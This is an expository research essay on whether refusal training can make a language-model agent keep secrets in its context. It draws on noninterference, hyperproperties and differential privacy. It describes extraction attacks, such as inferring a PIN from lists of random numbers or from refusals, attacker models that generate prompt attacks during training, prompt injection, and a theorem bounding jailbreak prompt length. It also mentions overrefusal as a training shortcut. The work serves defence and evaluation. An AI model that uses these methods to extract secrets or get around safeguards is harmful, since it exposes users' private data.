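# Can refusal training guarantee that a language model agent keeps a secret?

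## Secrets in an agent's context, refusal training and noninterference

A language model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions on somebody's behalf, such as reading files, searching a mailbox, running code or sending messages. It often needs passwords, health records or private instructions for this work, and it receives them as plain text mixed in with everything else it reads. Developers train the models inside these agents to refuse when an outsider asks for such things. Noninterference, an older and much stricter standard from computer security, requires that nothing the outsider sees depend on the secret.

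Suppose an assistant's instructions contain a two-digit PIN, say 42, and an order never to reveal it. A stranger messages the assistant to ask for the PIN, and the assistant refuses. The stranger then asks for twenty random two-digit numbers. There is nothing wrong with that request, so the assistant writes a list, which looks like any other list of random numbers.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested a version of this case on eight commercial models. They first asked for the number outright in five ways, from a plain question to an order to repeat the whole system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any user's message). All 160 attempts failed, and some models denied having a secret. They then collected the models' answers to harmless requests and trained a small model to guess the secret from them. For two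 of the eight models, with the best choice of request, it guessed every two-digit number correctly, so those models' answers depended on the secret even though they didn't reveal it when asked.

### How an agent works and why it holds secrets

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model's context is the text it receives when it produces an output. Its weights, the numbers set in training, don't change between conversations, so any information it has about the current user must be in the context.

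An agent runs this in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model builds a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something, such as run a command, and report the result. The program carries out each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a message for the user. When the user replies, the program also sends the history, including the earlier tool calls. Within a turn, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation meant to preserve what has happened so far.

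*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) represents a conversation as a list of prompts and responses, *p*₁, *r*₁, *p*₂, *r*₂ and so on. The model samples each response from a distribution that depends on everything before it in the list. A tool result is part of the next prompt. A PIN in *p*₁ is therefore an input to every later response, including responses to requests that have nothing to do with PINs. The loop itself does not remove the PIN from the model's input when the stranger asks for random numbers.

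Secrets enter an agent's context in several ways. A personal assistant may load a memory file about its owner at the start of every conversation. Fairoze and colleagues wrote such a file for their tests, with a name, a time zone, an account PIN and a note to treat the whole file as confidential. Developers put private instructions in the system prompt. Tool results also bring in secrets that nobody planned for, as when an agent looking for a flight confirmation opens a message and reads whatever else is in it. Designers could try to keep all this out of the context, but the simplest way to let a model use a number such as a PIN is to include it there.

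Who counts as an outsider depends on the agent. The stranger in the PIN case sees only the replies. The operator of a website the agent visits sees which pages it fetches and when, and the recipient of an email sees the email. Anyone who claims that an agent keeps a secret therefore has to name the observer, the party who must not learn it, and list which of the agent's outputs and actions that party can see.

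Models also carry secrets in their weights. A model may reproduce a phone number from its training data, or it may have learned a fact that later training taught it to deny. These problems have their own research literature, but they differ from the PIN case in how easily the secret can be changed, which matters for everything below. Anyone who controls the agent can change 42 to 17 in the memory file, change nothing else and run the same model again. To make the same comparison for a secret in the weights, they would have to train the model again on altered data.

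### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations in which the assistant responds as it should, including refusals, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

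Developers can train secrecy as one case of following an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of an agent's input. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system message, developer, user, tool. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the case above, in which the system message is "Do not reveal the PIN 1234", the user asks for the PIN, and the model should refuse.

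*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a small training recipe with five levels of authority. The supervised stage uses about 10,000 examples, most of them without conflicting instructions, but about 1,000 contain obvious conflicts to teach the model a basic refusal. The second stage uses about 8,700 prompts with conflicting instructions, each paired with a better and a worse response, and trains the model to prefer the better one. This method, direct preference optimization, uses fixed pairs of responses and needs no grader during training. For one type of conflict, the better response comes from a pool of fifteen stock refusals.

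The OpenAI recipe is more elaborate. Each task that Guo and colleagues built has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for an attack, and a short Python program that checks the response. The task types include a secret PIN, a partial PIN and a password. During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the attack. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the response passes, and revises the message, until it stops or its budget runs out. The model being trained then answers the final attack several times. The Python program scores each answer, and the update makes passing answers more likely. Because the attacker tests its messages on the latest version, the attacks get harder as the defence improves.

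A model can cheat at this by refusing whenever it sees the word "password", but then it is useless, even though it never gives a password away. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a plain-language companion to the dataset, describes overrefusal as the classic shortcut. To block it, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which refusing counts as failure. In one task, the instruction includes the password "harmony" and a note that it is not confidential.

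All of this pushes a model to distinguish forbidden requests from permitted ones, which is harder than refusing everything. But the grader scores each response separately. It can check whether the response to this attack, with this PIN in the context, broke the rule, but it never compares that response with the one the model would have given if the PIN had been 17.

### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They had in mind computers shared by many people, some of whom handle classified material that others must not see. They modelled the computer as a machine with a state, commands that change the state, and an output for each user. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

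To write this as a formula, let *w* be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from the secret group deleted, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has run *w*. The secret group does not interfere with *u* if, for every *w*,

view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*w*)).

The secret group's commands are the secret inputs, everyone else's commands are the public inputs, and *u*'s view is the public output. The formula compares a run with secret inputs to one without them, but it also covers a change from one secret to another. If two sequences have the same public inputs, removing their secret commands leaves the same sequence. Each original sequence gives *u* the same view as this shared sequence, so both give *u* the same view.

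In the PIN case, the secret input is the line of text that holds the PIN, the public inputs are the stranger's messages, and the public outputs are the replies. Noninterference would require the list of random numbers to be the same whether that line held 42, 17 or no number. A model that samples its output can write different lists even with the same PIN, so the comparison has to be between the probabilities of lists.

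Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the observer as someone who experiments on the machine, submitting actions and examining the outputs to try to work out whether the secret commands took place. The system is secure if no experiment can reveal this. Rushby also explains why this definition improved on earlier access-control models. Those models described a mechanism for enforcing security, and it was easy to construct systems that followed their rules but were obviously insecure. Noninterference specifies the result and leaves the mechanism open, so training is admissible if it can achieve that result.

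The definition is strict, but it does not cover everything people might mean by keeping a secret. Goguen and Meseguer exclude the case where somebody infers a secret from information they have a right to. If the owner's PIN is the last two digits of their year of birth and the stranger knows the year, the stranger may well guess the PIN even though the assistant has not interfered with anything.

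### One transcript or two

A tester can check for a refusal in a single transcript. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of requirement a trace property. A trace is the record of one run of a system, and a trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if every one of its traces is in the set. Access control is a trace property, because one can check each operation in a run against the rights of whoever requested it. "The assistant never states the PIN" is also a trace property. The privacy benchmarks that Fairoze and colleagues criticise test for a trace property too, since a judge checks whether the output states the secret verbatim, paraphrases it or directly implies it.

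Checking for noninterference takes at least a second run with the same messages and a different secret, because a single transcript can't show whether the assistant's reply depends on the secret. Suppose the assistant answers "The PIN is 42", and the PIN is in fact 42. In practice this would nearly always be a leak, but an assistant that gives the same answer whatever the PIN is reveals nothing about it. A refusal, on the other hand, can leak information. If the assistant apologizes at the start of its refusals only when the PIN is even, a stranger who knows this can learn from any refusal whether the PIN is even or odd.

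Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word hyperproperty for requirements such as noninterference. A trace property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so a hyperproperty accepts or rejects the whole collection of runs that a system can produce. For a deterministic program, two runs refute noninterference if they have the same public inputs but different secrets and different public outputs. To prove noninterference, Clarkson and Schneider use a method from earlier work that combines the program with a renamed copy of itself. The proof shows that if both start with equal public variables and any secret ones, their public variables are still equal at the end. When a model samples its replies, two replies may differ by chance, so a single pair of runs is no longer enough to refute noninterference.

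One of Clarkson and Schneider's results bears directly on training. Removing some of a system's possible behaviours preserves any trace property it has, because every remaining run was already acceptable, but it can destroy a hyperproperty. Their example is a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the bit is. Without the first two options, the program always outputs the secret.

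Refusal training largely makes certain responses rarer. Suppose it worked perfectly, so that the assistant with PIN 42 never again wrote a response containing 42. Every transcript would pass the single-run test. But the number missing from its random lists would now be 42, and with a different PIN it would be a different number. A checker that searches responses for the PIN would reward this, because it would penalize a truly random list that happened to include 42. Better refusal scores are therefore not evidence by themselves of progress towards noninterference, and they can improve while noninterference gets worse.

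### The question and three answers

To guarantee noninterference for a given observer and a secret at a given place in the context, training must ensure that, for any series of messages the observer might send, the observer sees the same outputs with the same probabilities whatever the secret's value. This must hold even for values and messages that nobody tried during training. The model must also remain a working assistant. A model that answered everyone with the same fixed sentence would satisfy noninterference, but its owner couldn't use it to log in to an account.

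One approach is to leave the model unchanged and enforce secrecy in the program around it. The program labels data by source and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would send it to the wrong place. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that Garby and colleagues examine, work this way. Another approach is to train for noninterference directly, by rewarding the model for responding the same way whatever the secret is. A third is to give up noninterference as the goal, on the grounds that a useful assistant has to reveal something, and instead set rules for what it may release, to whom and how much.

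## Which secrecy properties are well defined for a model that samples its output

Each of these approaches needs a target property that is well defined for a model that can answer the same message differently with the same PIN in its context. Computer security and cryptography offer several candidates. Some apply to language models almost unchanged, and one becomes vacuous. Whether a reply satisfies the property that privacy benchmarks mostly use depends on who reads the reply.

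### What a definition has to fix

Let *P*(*y* | *s*, *m*) be the probability that the observer sees *y* when the secret is *s* and the observer follows strategy *m*. A strategy is a rule for choosing each message based on the replies so far, so *y* may be a whole conversation. Writing this probability down requires some choices.

A definition of secrecy has to specify what the observer can see. Suppose an assistant writes the same random lists with the same probabilities whatever its PIN is, but reasons privately for longer before answering when it has certain PINs. Someone who only reads the lists learns nothing about the PIN, but someone who also times the replies may learn a good deal. Tool calls may be visible too. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the observer's view as the ordered list of everything that leaves the system, including the final answer. It compares raw bytes,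 so a copy of the secret that the agent has encoded, paraphrased or split into pieces still counts as a leak. The list records order but not delay, so anyone worried about timing would have to add it.

The set of possible secrets is easy to state for a PIN and hard for a diagnosis. If a tester changes "diabetes" to "asthma" in a health record but leaves the insulin prescription, an observer can still infer diabetes from the prescription, even though the diagnosis line had no influence on the output. The tester has to decide whether the prescription is part of the secret. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, mention a smaller case, in which a pronoun next to a deleted name reveals the person's gender. They also replace each deleted passage with an equal number of placeholder tokens, because otherwise the length of the context would change with the secret.

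Some definitions must specify a prior, which is how likely the observer thinks each value of the secret is before seeing any output. The approximate definitions must also specify the number of queries, because small leaks add up.

### Deterministic noninterference

In lecture slides on information flow, Chong traces the two-run test for deterministic programs to Cohen's 1976 concept of "strong dependency". This test doesn't work for a model that samples its output, because chance alone can make the two runs differ.

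The usual repair is to count the random numbers behind the sampling as one more input. Let *f*(*s*, *m*, *r*) be what the observer sees when the software samples with random numbers *r*. Deterministic noninterference then requires

*f*(*s*, *m*, *r*) = *f*(*t*, *m*, *r*) for all secrets *s* and *t*, all strategies *m* and all *r*.

Requiring that the output not change with the secret for any fixed random draw is well defined but often stricter than necessary. An assistant that draws a random number from 00 to 99, adds its PIN and reports the last two digits of the sum fails this requirement, because for any particular draw the answer changes with the PIN. But an observer who doesn't know the draw learns nothing about the PIN, because each of the 100 answers is equally likely whatever the PIN is. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. The strict requirement is the right one only against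 an observer who knows the random numbers.

In practice, a tester who compares two runs with the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence, may still see small differences that have nothing to do with the secret. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking which model a provider really ran, describes the result of fixing the seed as "near-deterministic". The FIDES guarantee of explicit secrecy, the weaker property that ignores implicit flows, has a similar limit because it assumes a deterministic model, as Garby and colleagues note.

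One could instead ignore probabilities and require only that the same outputs be possible for every secret. For a language model, this requirement rules out almost nothing. The model gives each token *v* a score *z*ᵥ and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*ᵥ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. These probabilities are always above zero, so every text is possible with every PIN unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, an assistant whose PIN is 42 could answer "The PIN is 42" nearly every time and still meet the requirement.

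### Probabilistic noninterference

The version that fits a sampling model compares probabilities:

*P*(*y* | *s*, *m*) = *P*(*y* | *t*, *m*) for all *s*, *t*, *m* and *y*.

Garby and colleagues treat this as the standard definition and state it for an observer who sees only part of each run. They group runs that look the same to the observer, add up the probabilities in each group, and compare the totals across secrets. The assistant's private log may therefore contain the PIN, as long as what the observer sees has the same probabilities for every PIN.

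If the observer sees all the text that the model writes, the condition holds if, after every possible conversation, the model's next-token probabilities are the same for every PIN. This is enough because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the model first reasons in private, the reasoning can depend on the PIN, as long as the probabilities of its replies, averaged over all the reasoning it might have done, do not.

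This definition requires an observer and a set of possible secrets, but no prior and no limit on queries. If each reply carries no information about the secret, a thousand replies carry none either. The definition is either met or not, and a shift of one in a billion in one token's probability violates it. Nothing obvious would make a network that reads the PIN with the rest of its input produce exactly the same output probabilities whatever the PIN is, so most practical work uses approximations.

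### When the agent may never answer

An agent may also fail to finish, because it gets stuck in a loop or because the program around it stops it for breaking a rule. If this happens with only some PINs, an observer can learn something about the PIN from the missing output. Garby and colleagues point out that almost all guarantees of this kind allow such a leak, and they work out what allowing it should mean for a system that samples.

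They let the probabilities of the visible results add up to less than one, and count the missing part as the probability that the run never ends. Let μ(*y*) and ν(*y*) be the probabilities of result *y* under two different secrets. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires that some ω exist, with total at most one, such that

μ(*y*) ≤ ω(*y*) and ν(*y*) ≤ ω(*y*) for every *y*.

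In other words, one could make the two distributions equal just by letting more runs finish. The smallest possible ω takes the larger of μ(*y*) and ν(*y*) at each *y*, so the condition holds exactly when these larger values sum to at most one.

A bound on the leakage follows in two lines. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Adding over all results gives

½ Σ μ(*y*) + ½ Σ ν(*y*) + ½ Σ |μ(*y*) − ν(*y*)| ≤ 1.

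The last term on the left is the statistical distance between the two distributions, written Δ(μ, ν). Each total falls short of one by the probability of not terminating, div(μ) or div(ν), so

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

Leakage is at most the agent's average probability of not terminating. If the agent always terminates, this bound is zero and the property is ordinary probabilistic noninterference.

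Suppose an assistant tosses a coin to answer "yes" or "no", but hangs instead of saying "no" if its PIN is odd. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" are ½ and ½ with an even PIN, and ½ and 0 with an odd one. The larger probability for each answer is ½, and these add up to one, so the assistant passes. The distance between the two cases is ¼, exactly the bound. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, and report that this was a mistake. Here it would compare an even split with a constant "yes" and reject an assistant whose only fault is hanging.

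They prove the property for every program in a small programming language for agents, and credit Smith and Alpízar with essentially the same definition for programs that make random choices. Whether the property suits a deployed agent depends on what the observer can see. Most services have a time limit, after which the user gets an error message. An observer who sees the message can tell that the run stalled, and can try again.

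### Approximate versions, with numbers for the PIN

If exact equality is out of reach, one can ask how far apart the distributions are. The most direct measure is statistical distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Li and colleagues write approximate noninterference as a limit on it:

Δ(*P*(· | *s*, *m*), *P*(· | *t*, *m*)) ≤ δ for all *s*, *t* and *m*.

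They use this as a standard for comparison and don't claim that their own system meets it. If the secret is equally likely to be *s* or *t*, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½ + δ/2.

Suppose an assistant's PIN is one of 100 equally likely two-digit values and that, when asked for random two-digit numbers, the assistant draws evenly from the other 99. Real models don't draw evenly, but this is what perfect avoidance would look like. If the PIN is 42, the assistant writes 17 with probability 1/99 and 42 with probability zero, and if the PIN is 17, these probabilities are swapped. Every other number has the same probability under both PINs, so the statistical distance between the two output distributions is 1/99 for a single number.

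An observer who collects numbers can cross off every value that appears. The true PIN always stays on the list, and each of the other 99 values remains after *k* numbers with probability (98/99)^*k*. The expected number of candidates left is therefore 1 + 99 × (98/99)^*k*.

| Numbers seen | Expected candidates left | Chance of naming the PIN at the first try | Statistical distance between two PINs |
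|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| 20 | about 82 | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| 200 | about 14 | 7.5% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 99.8% | over 0.999 |

One list of 20 numbers is nearly harmless. Fifty lists give the PIN away, and nothing in any of them looks like a disclosure.

Differential privacy, a standard developed for publishing statistics about databases, uses two numbers. Thareja and colleagues apply it to the text in a model's context. In the notation used here, it requires that for every set *E* of possible views

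*P*(*E* | *s*, *m*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(*E* | *t*, *m*) + δ.

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is an allowance for events that break the limit. With ε = 0, the inequality reduces to the limit on statistical distance. In the PIN example, let *E* be "the number is 42", *s* = 17 and *t* = 42. The left side is 1/99 and the first term on the right is zero, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality unless δ is at least 1/99.

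An assistant that avoids its PIN only half the time has a finite ε. If it writes the PIN with probability 1/200 and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other numbers, the largest ratio is about 2 and ε is about 0.7. But the worst-case ε adds up over queries, and after 20 numbers it is about 14, a ratio of over a million. The worst case is a list of twenty 42s, which hardly ever occurs, but a guarantee over all possible outputs has to cover it.

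δ needs to be much smaller than people might expect. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, explain it as the probability that privacy fails. Their example is an algorithm that outputs 0 except with probability δ, when it outputs something that identifies the data completely. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0. They suggest thinking of δ as about 10⁻⁸ and ε as about 0.1. An assistant that answers "no" to everything but blurts out its PIN in one reply out of 99 has the same statistical distance, 1/99, as the one that avoids its PIN in a single random number. After 200 replies from the blurting assistant, the observer knows the PIN for certain with 87% probability. After 200 numbers from the avoiding one, about 14 candidates remain.

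Mutual information does separate these two cases. It is the average drop in the observer's uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

*I*(*S*; *Y*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *Y*).

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a conditional form that excludes whatever the policy allows the observer to know. With 100 equally likely PINs, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. One number from the avoiding assistant leaves 99 equally likely values, so it leaks log₂(100/99) = 0.0145 bits, and 20 numbers leak about 0.29 bits. One reply from the blurting assistant leaks 6.64/99 = 0.067 bits on average, more than four times as much as one number from the avoiding assistant.

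Measures of uncertainty require a prior for the observer, and that prior may be wrong. *Belief in Information Flow* criticises them for this and proposes measuring the accuracy of the observer's beliefs instead. Suppose the real PIN is 42, but a stranger is 99% sure that it is 17 and spreads the last 1% evenly over the other values. The stranger then sees the avoiding assistant write 17, which rules out 17. Their uncertainty rises from 0.15 bits to 6.63, which looks like negative leakage, even though the probability they give to 42 has risen a hundredfold, from about 0.0001 to 0.01. Statistical distance and differential privacy avoid the problem because they compare secrets directly and don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

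### The guessing game

Fairoze and colleagues define leakage through a game in which an adversary tries to answer a yes-or-no question (a predicate) about the context, such as "Is the PIN even?"

1. A challenger draws a context at random from a known distribution.
2. The adversary chooses a prompt from an allowed set and receives a reply that the model samples with that context. They repeat this *k* times.
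3. The adversary answers the question, and wins if the answer is right.

The adversary's accuracy is its probability of winning. Before the game, it can query the public model on contexts it writes itself to estimate how likely each reply is when the answer is yes and when it is no. These practice queries don't count towards *k*. During the game, for each answer, it multiplies the likelihoods of the replies it receives, then picks the answer with the larger product. This is the best method when yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Otherwise, the adversary should multiply each product by the prior probability of that answer before comparing them.

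The prior also affects how to interpret the score. On the question "Is the PIN 42?", an adversary that always says no is right 99% of the time without learning anything. Thareja and colleagues correct for this in a similar game, where an attacker picks the hidden text from a list of candidates. They subtract the success rate the attacker would have without seeing the output, which is 20% for five equally likely candidates. For the avoiding assistant after 200 numbers, the best adversary's gain in naming the PIN would be 6.5 percentage points (7.5% minus 1%).

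Identifying a secret with *m* possible values takes about log₂ *m* yes-or-no questions, rounded up, so a two-digit PIN takes seven. This works only if the set of values is finite, so Fairoze and colleagues exclude free-text secrets. But a single yes-or-no question about a free text, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy, still fits the game.

The game makes most of its assumptions explicit: the contexts and their probabilities, the allowed prompts, the number of queries and, in this version, an observer who sees sampled text but no internal probabilities. It is weaker than noninterference in two ways. First, one predicate can miss a leak that another would catch. For example, a model that always reveals only the first digit of its PIN does not help the adversary answer "Is the PIN even?" Second, the score depends on the adversary, so a failure to win may mean only that a better decoder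 was needed. If no adversary could do better than guessing from the prior on any question, with any prompts and any number of queries, the model would satisfy probabilistic noninterference for the observer in the game. Nobody can run that many games, so a measured accuracy is a lower limit on the leak.

### "The text does not reveal it"

The usual standard for secrecy is whether a reply reveals the secret, as determined by a person, a program that searches for the exact string, or another language model.

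Secrecy is well defined when it means not outputting an exact string. If recognizing a leak takes judgment, secrecy is undefined until we specify who the reader is and what they know. For example, "I set it to the year I was born" reveals the secret to the owner's sister, who knows the year, but tells a stranger very little. Some hints are also hard for any reader to spot. In the experiments in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories that never used their secret word but still leaned towards or away from it.

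Alpay and Alpay test for leaks by planting a canary, an artificial marker such as BETA_CANARY_0000, and searching for it in the output. They note that finding the canary proves a leak, but not finding it doesn't rule one out, since the model may have paraphrased the secret or the secret may have affected the reply in some other way. They call the search one "distinguisher" among many.

A hit is proof only because such a marker would almost never appear by chance, but a PIN could. Alpay and Alpay run a matched control without the attack and subtract the rate at which the marker appears there. For the PIN, the matching control would count how often the assistant writes 42 when its PIN is 17. The test would then compare replies under different secrets instead of judging each reply on its own.

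### Why "never say it" conflicts with noninterference

A model can satisfy both goals only by excluding a whole class of outputs, even though noninterference sounds like a stricter version of the other goal.

Suppose that the model never writes the secret it holds. For every value *v* and every strategy *m*,

*P*(the output contains *v* | *v*, *m*) = 0.

Suppose also that it satisfies probabilistic noninterference. Then for every other secret *s*,

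*P*(the output contains *v* | *s*, *m*) = *P*(the output contains *v* | *v*, *m*) = 0.

So whatever secret it holds, the model never writes any value that the secret could have had.

Replacing exact equality with differential privacy doesn't help much. The same steps show that the probability of writing *v* is at most δ, however large ε is. A list of 20 random two-digit numbers contains a given number 18% of the time. An assistant that never writes its own PIN but still produces such lists therefore needs a δ of about 0.18, far above Gilbert and McMillan's rule of thumb of 10⁻⁸.

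An assistant that met both conditions for a two-digit PIN could not write any two-digit number for a stranger, even in a price, an age or a street address. If it withheld only the PIN, the stranger could ask it to repeat 00, then 01, and so on, and learn the PIN from the refusal. Noninterference requires it to treat all these requests alike, so it must repeat either every number, including the PIN, or none. Similarly, an assistant whose owner has one of fifty medical conditions could not name any of the fifty to outsiders, even in answer to a general question about asthma.

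For a random 128-bit key, the kind that encryption software uses, the conflict almost disappears. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If the assistant writes a thousand random keys but skips its own, the chance that skipping it changes the output is about 3 in 10³⁶. The assistant can therefore follow the rule "never write the key" and stay within any δ that matters. The stranger can still ask it to repeat candidates, but has almost no chance of reaching the right one.

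The conflict returns under a stricter rule. One of the confidentiality instructions in Fairoze and colleagues' tests forbids output of the protected value "in whole or in part". Suppose a model took this literally and only output random keys that differed from the real one in every position. The key has 32 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values. The real digit would never appear in its position, so an observer could work out the entire key from about 150 random keys. The conflict depends on the number of possible values for the smallest piece the rule protects.

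Searching an assistant's output for its PIN can report leaks where there are none. An assistant that draws evenly from all 100 numbers, including its PIN, reveals nothing however many lists the observer collects, yet 18% of its 20-number lists contain the PIN and count as leaks. The search never flags the assistant that avoids its PIN, even though an observer who collects a thousand of its numbers can identify the PIN as the one missing.

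Fairoze and colleagues define a measure of suppression that tells them apart. For an *N*-digit secret it is

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret) / 10^−*N*,

where the rate is a share of the *N*-digit numbers that the model writes. The avoiding assistant scores 1 and the even-handed one scores 0. A negative score would mean that the model writes its secret more often than chance, which also leaks. A score of zero does not establish noninterference, because the secret might still affect the other numbers or the length of the reply.

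### What samples can settle

How many replies a tester needs in order to compare two PINs depends on whether the tester knows what to look for. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out the cost for a tester who has no idea where two distributions over *n* outcomes might differ. To tell equal distributions from ones at least η apart takes, up to a constant factor, the larger of

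*n*^(2/3) / η^(4/3) and *n*^(1/2) / η²

samples, where η is twice the statistical distance. For single numbers from the avoiding assistant, *n* is 100 and η is 2/99, which comes to roughly 25,000. For whole lists of 20 numbers, *n* is 10⁴⁰ and the formula gives more than 10²⁷ lists. A tester who suspects avoidance needs only about 500 numbers for each PIN, because an even draw would miss 42 that many times in a row with a probability under 1%.

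Testers of real models rely on this kind of shortcut. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a way to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. The tester compares the provider's replies with those of a reference copy, using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two texts are. This can work because a language model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so it has far fewer likely outputs than possible ones. The same test would work for comparing one model's replies when it is given two different PINs. If the test finds a clear difference, the model is very probably violating noninterference. If it finds none, there may still be a difference that the kernel misses or that only appears with untested prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that finite observations alone can't establish even their approximate property for an agent in unrestricted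 contexts.

Differential privacy with δ = 0 is even harder to verify. Gilbert and McMillan proved that no finite number of samples is enough if the tester knows nothing else about the algorithm. Their proof uses pairs of algorithms that behave the same except on one very rare output, where the ratio between two probabilities is within the privacy limit for one algorithm and far above it for the other. A tester needs more samples to see a rarer output, and the output can be arbitrarily rare. With δ above zero, verification is possible in principle, but the number of samples grows at least as 1/α², where α is the margin of error on δ. Checking a δ of 10⁻⁸ with a margin of error of the same size would take around 10¹⁶ queries.

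They also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If *r* samples per secret are enough to verify the guarantee, then *r* samples are enough to tell some pair of secrets apart for any algorithm that clearly fails it. So if testers need only a few samples to check a guarantee, attackers need only a few to exploit a violation, and a strong guarantee takes many samples to check from outside.

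In the table, "from samples" means from replies alone, without access to the model's weights or internal probabilities.

| Property | Well defined for a sampling model? | Checkable on one run? | Testable from samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic noninterference | Only if the random numbers count as an input | No, it takes two runs with the same random numbers | Two runs can refute it if nothing else varies, but samples can't confirm it |
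| Same set of possible outputs | Yes, but nearly empty | No | Not usefully |
| Probabilistic noninterference | Yes, given an observer and a set of secrets | No | Samples can give strong evidence against it but can't confirm it |
| Termination-insensitive form | Yes, if the observer can't see that a run has stalled | No | As above, and the tester must decide how long to wait |
| Statistical distance at most δ | Yes, for a stated number of queries | No | For given prompts and few possible outputs, yes, but not for all prompts |
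| Differential privacy, δ = 0 | Yes, for a stated number of queries | No | No finite number of samples can verify it |
| Differential privacy, δ > 0 | Yes, for a stated number of queries | No | In principle, for given prompts, but very costly for small δ |
| Mutual information | Yes, given a prior and a number of queries | No | With few possible outputs, yes; for free text, decoders give lower limits |
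| Guessing game with a given adversary | Yes, given the contexts, prompts and number of queries | No, accuracy is a rate over many games | Yes, as a lower limit on leakage |
| The output never contains the exact secret | Yes | Yes, for that run | Yes, as a rate, but it doesn't measure what an observer learns |
| "The text does not reveal it" | Only relative to a named reader or judge | Yes, by that reader | Yes, as a rate, with the same limitation |

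## The case for enforcing secrecy outside the model

Sampled replies alone can't confirm that a model satisfies noninterference, so some people seek the guarantee outside the model. They expect a language model to make mistakes and sometimes to follow instructions planted by an attacker. They want ordinary code to control where the model's output may go, because programmers can inspect that code and sometimes prove properties of it.

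Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives developers a rule of thumb, which is to assume that anything an agent can do at its user's request can also happen because the model makes a mistake or an attacker injects a prompt. For example, an agent that can email a patient's health record to their doctor can also email it to a stranger. Refusal training makes the second email less likely, but a designer who follows the rule still prepares for the model to try to send it. Many products handle this by asking a person to approve each risky action. Microsoft objects that this scales poorly and that people stop paying attention to the requests.

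### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a theoretical reason to distrust behaviour that training has only made rare. They treat the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

We can write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊, with weight 1 − α. Training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If the prompt is far more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the model continues it mostly as P₋ would.

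The theorem makes two assumptions about P₋. It must behave badly after every prompt, so that if each sentence gets a score from −1 to +1, its average score never rises above some negative number γ. It must also remain distinguishable from P₊. However much text P₋ has already written, its next sentence must provide more than β units of further evidence, on average, that P₋ is the writer (the measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, in natural logarithms). Each such sentence in a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β. For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt of

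(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 7 and ε is 0.01, values in line with what Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. A four-sentence prompt is then enough for the attacker. If training makes the bad component another thousand times rarer without changing β, the attacker needs about one more sentence. But training may also change β. Wolf and colleagues measured a β about five times larger in a model with alignment training than in one without, and a larger β would make the prompt shorter.

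Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. Under further assumptions, a standing instruction such as "never reveal the PIN" adds sentences to that prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's refusals in a conversation also count as good text that the attacker has to outweigh. Sampling *n* replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log *n*)/β sentences.

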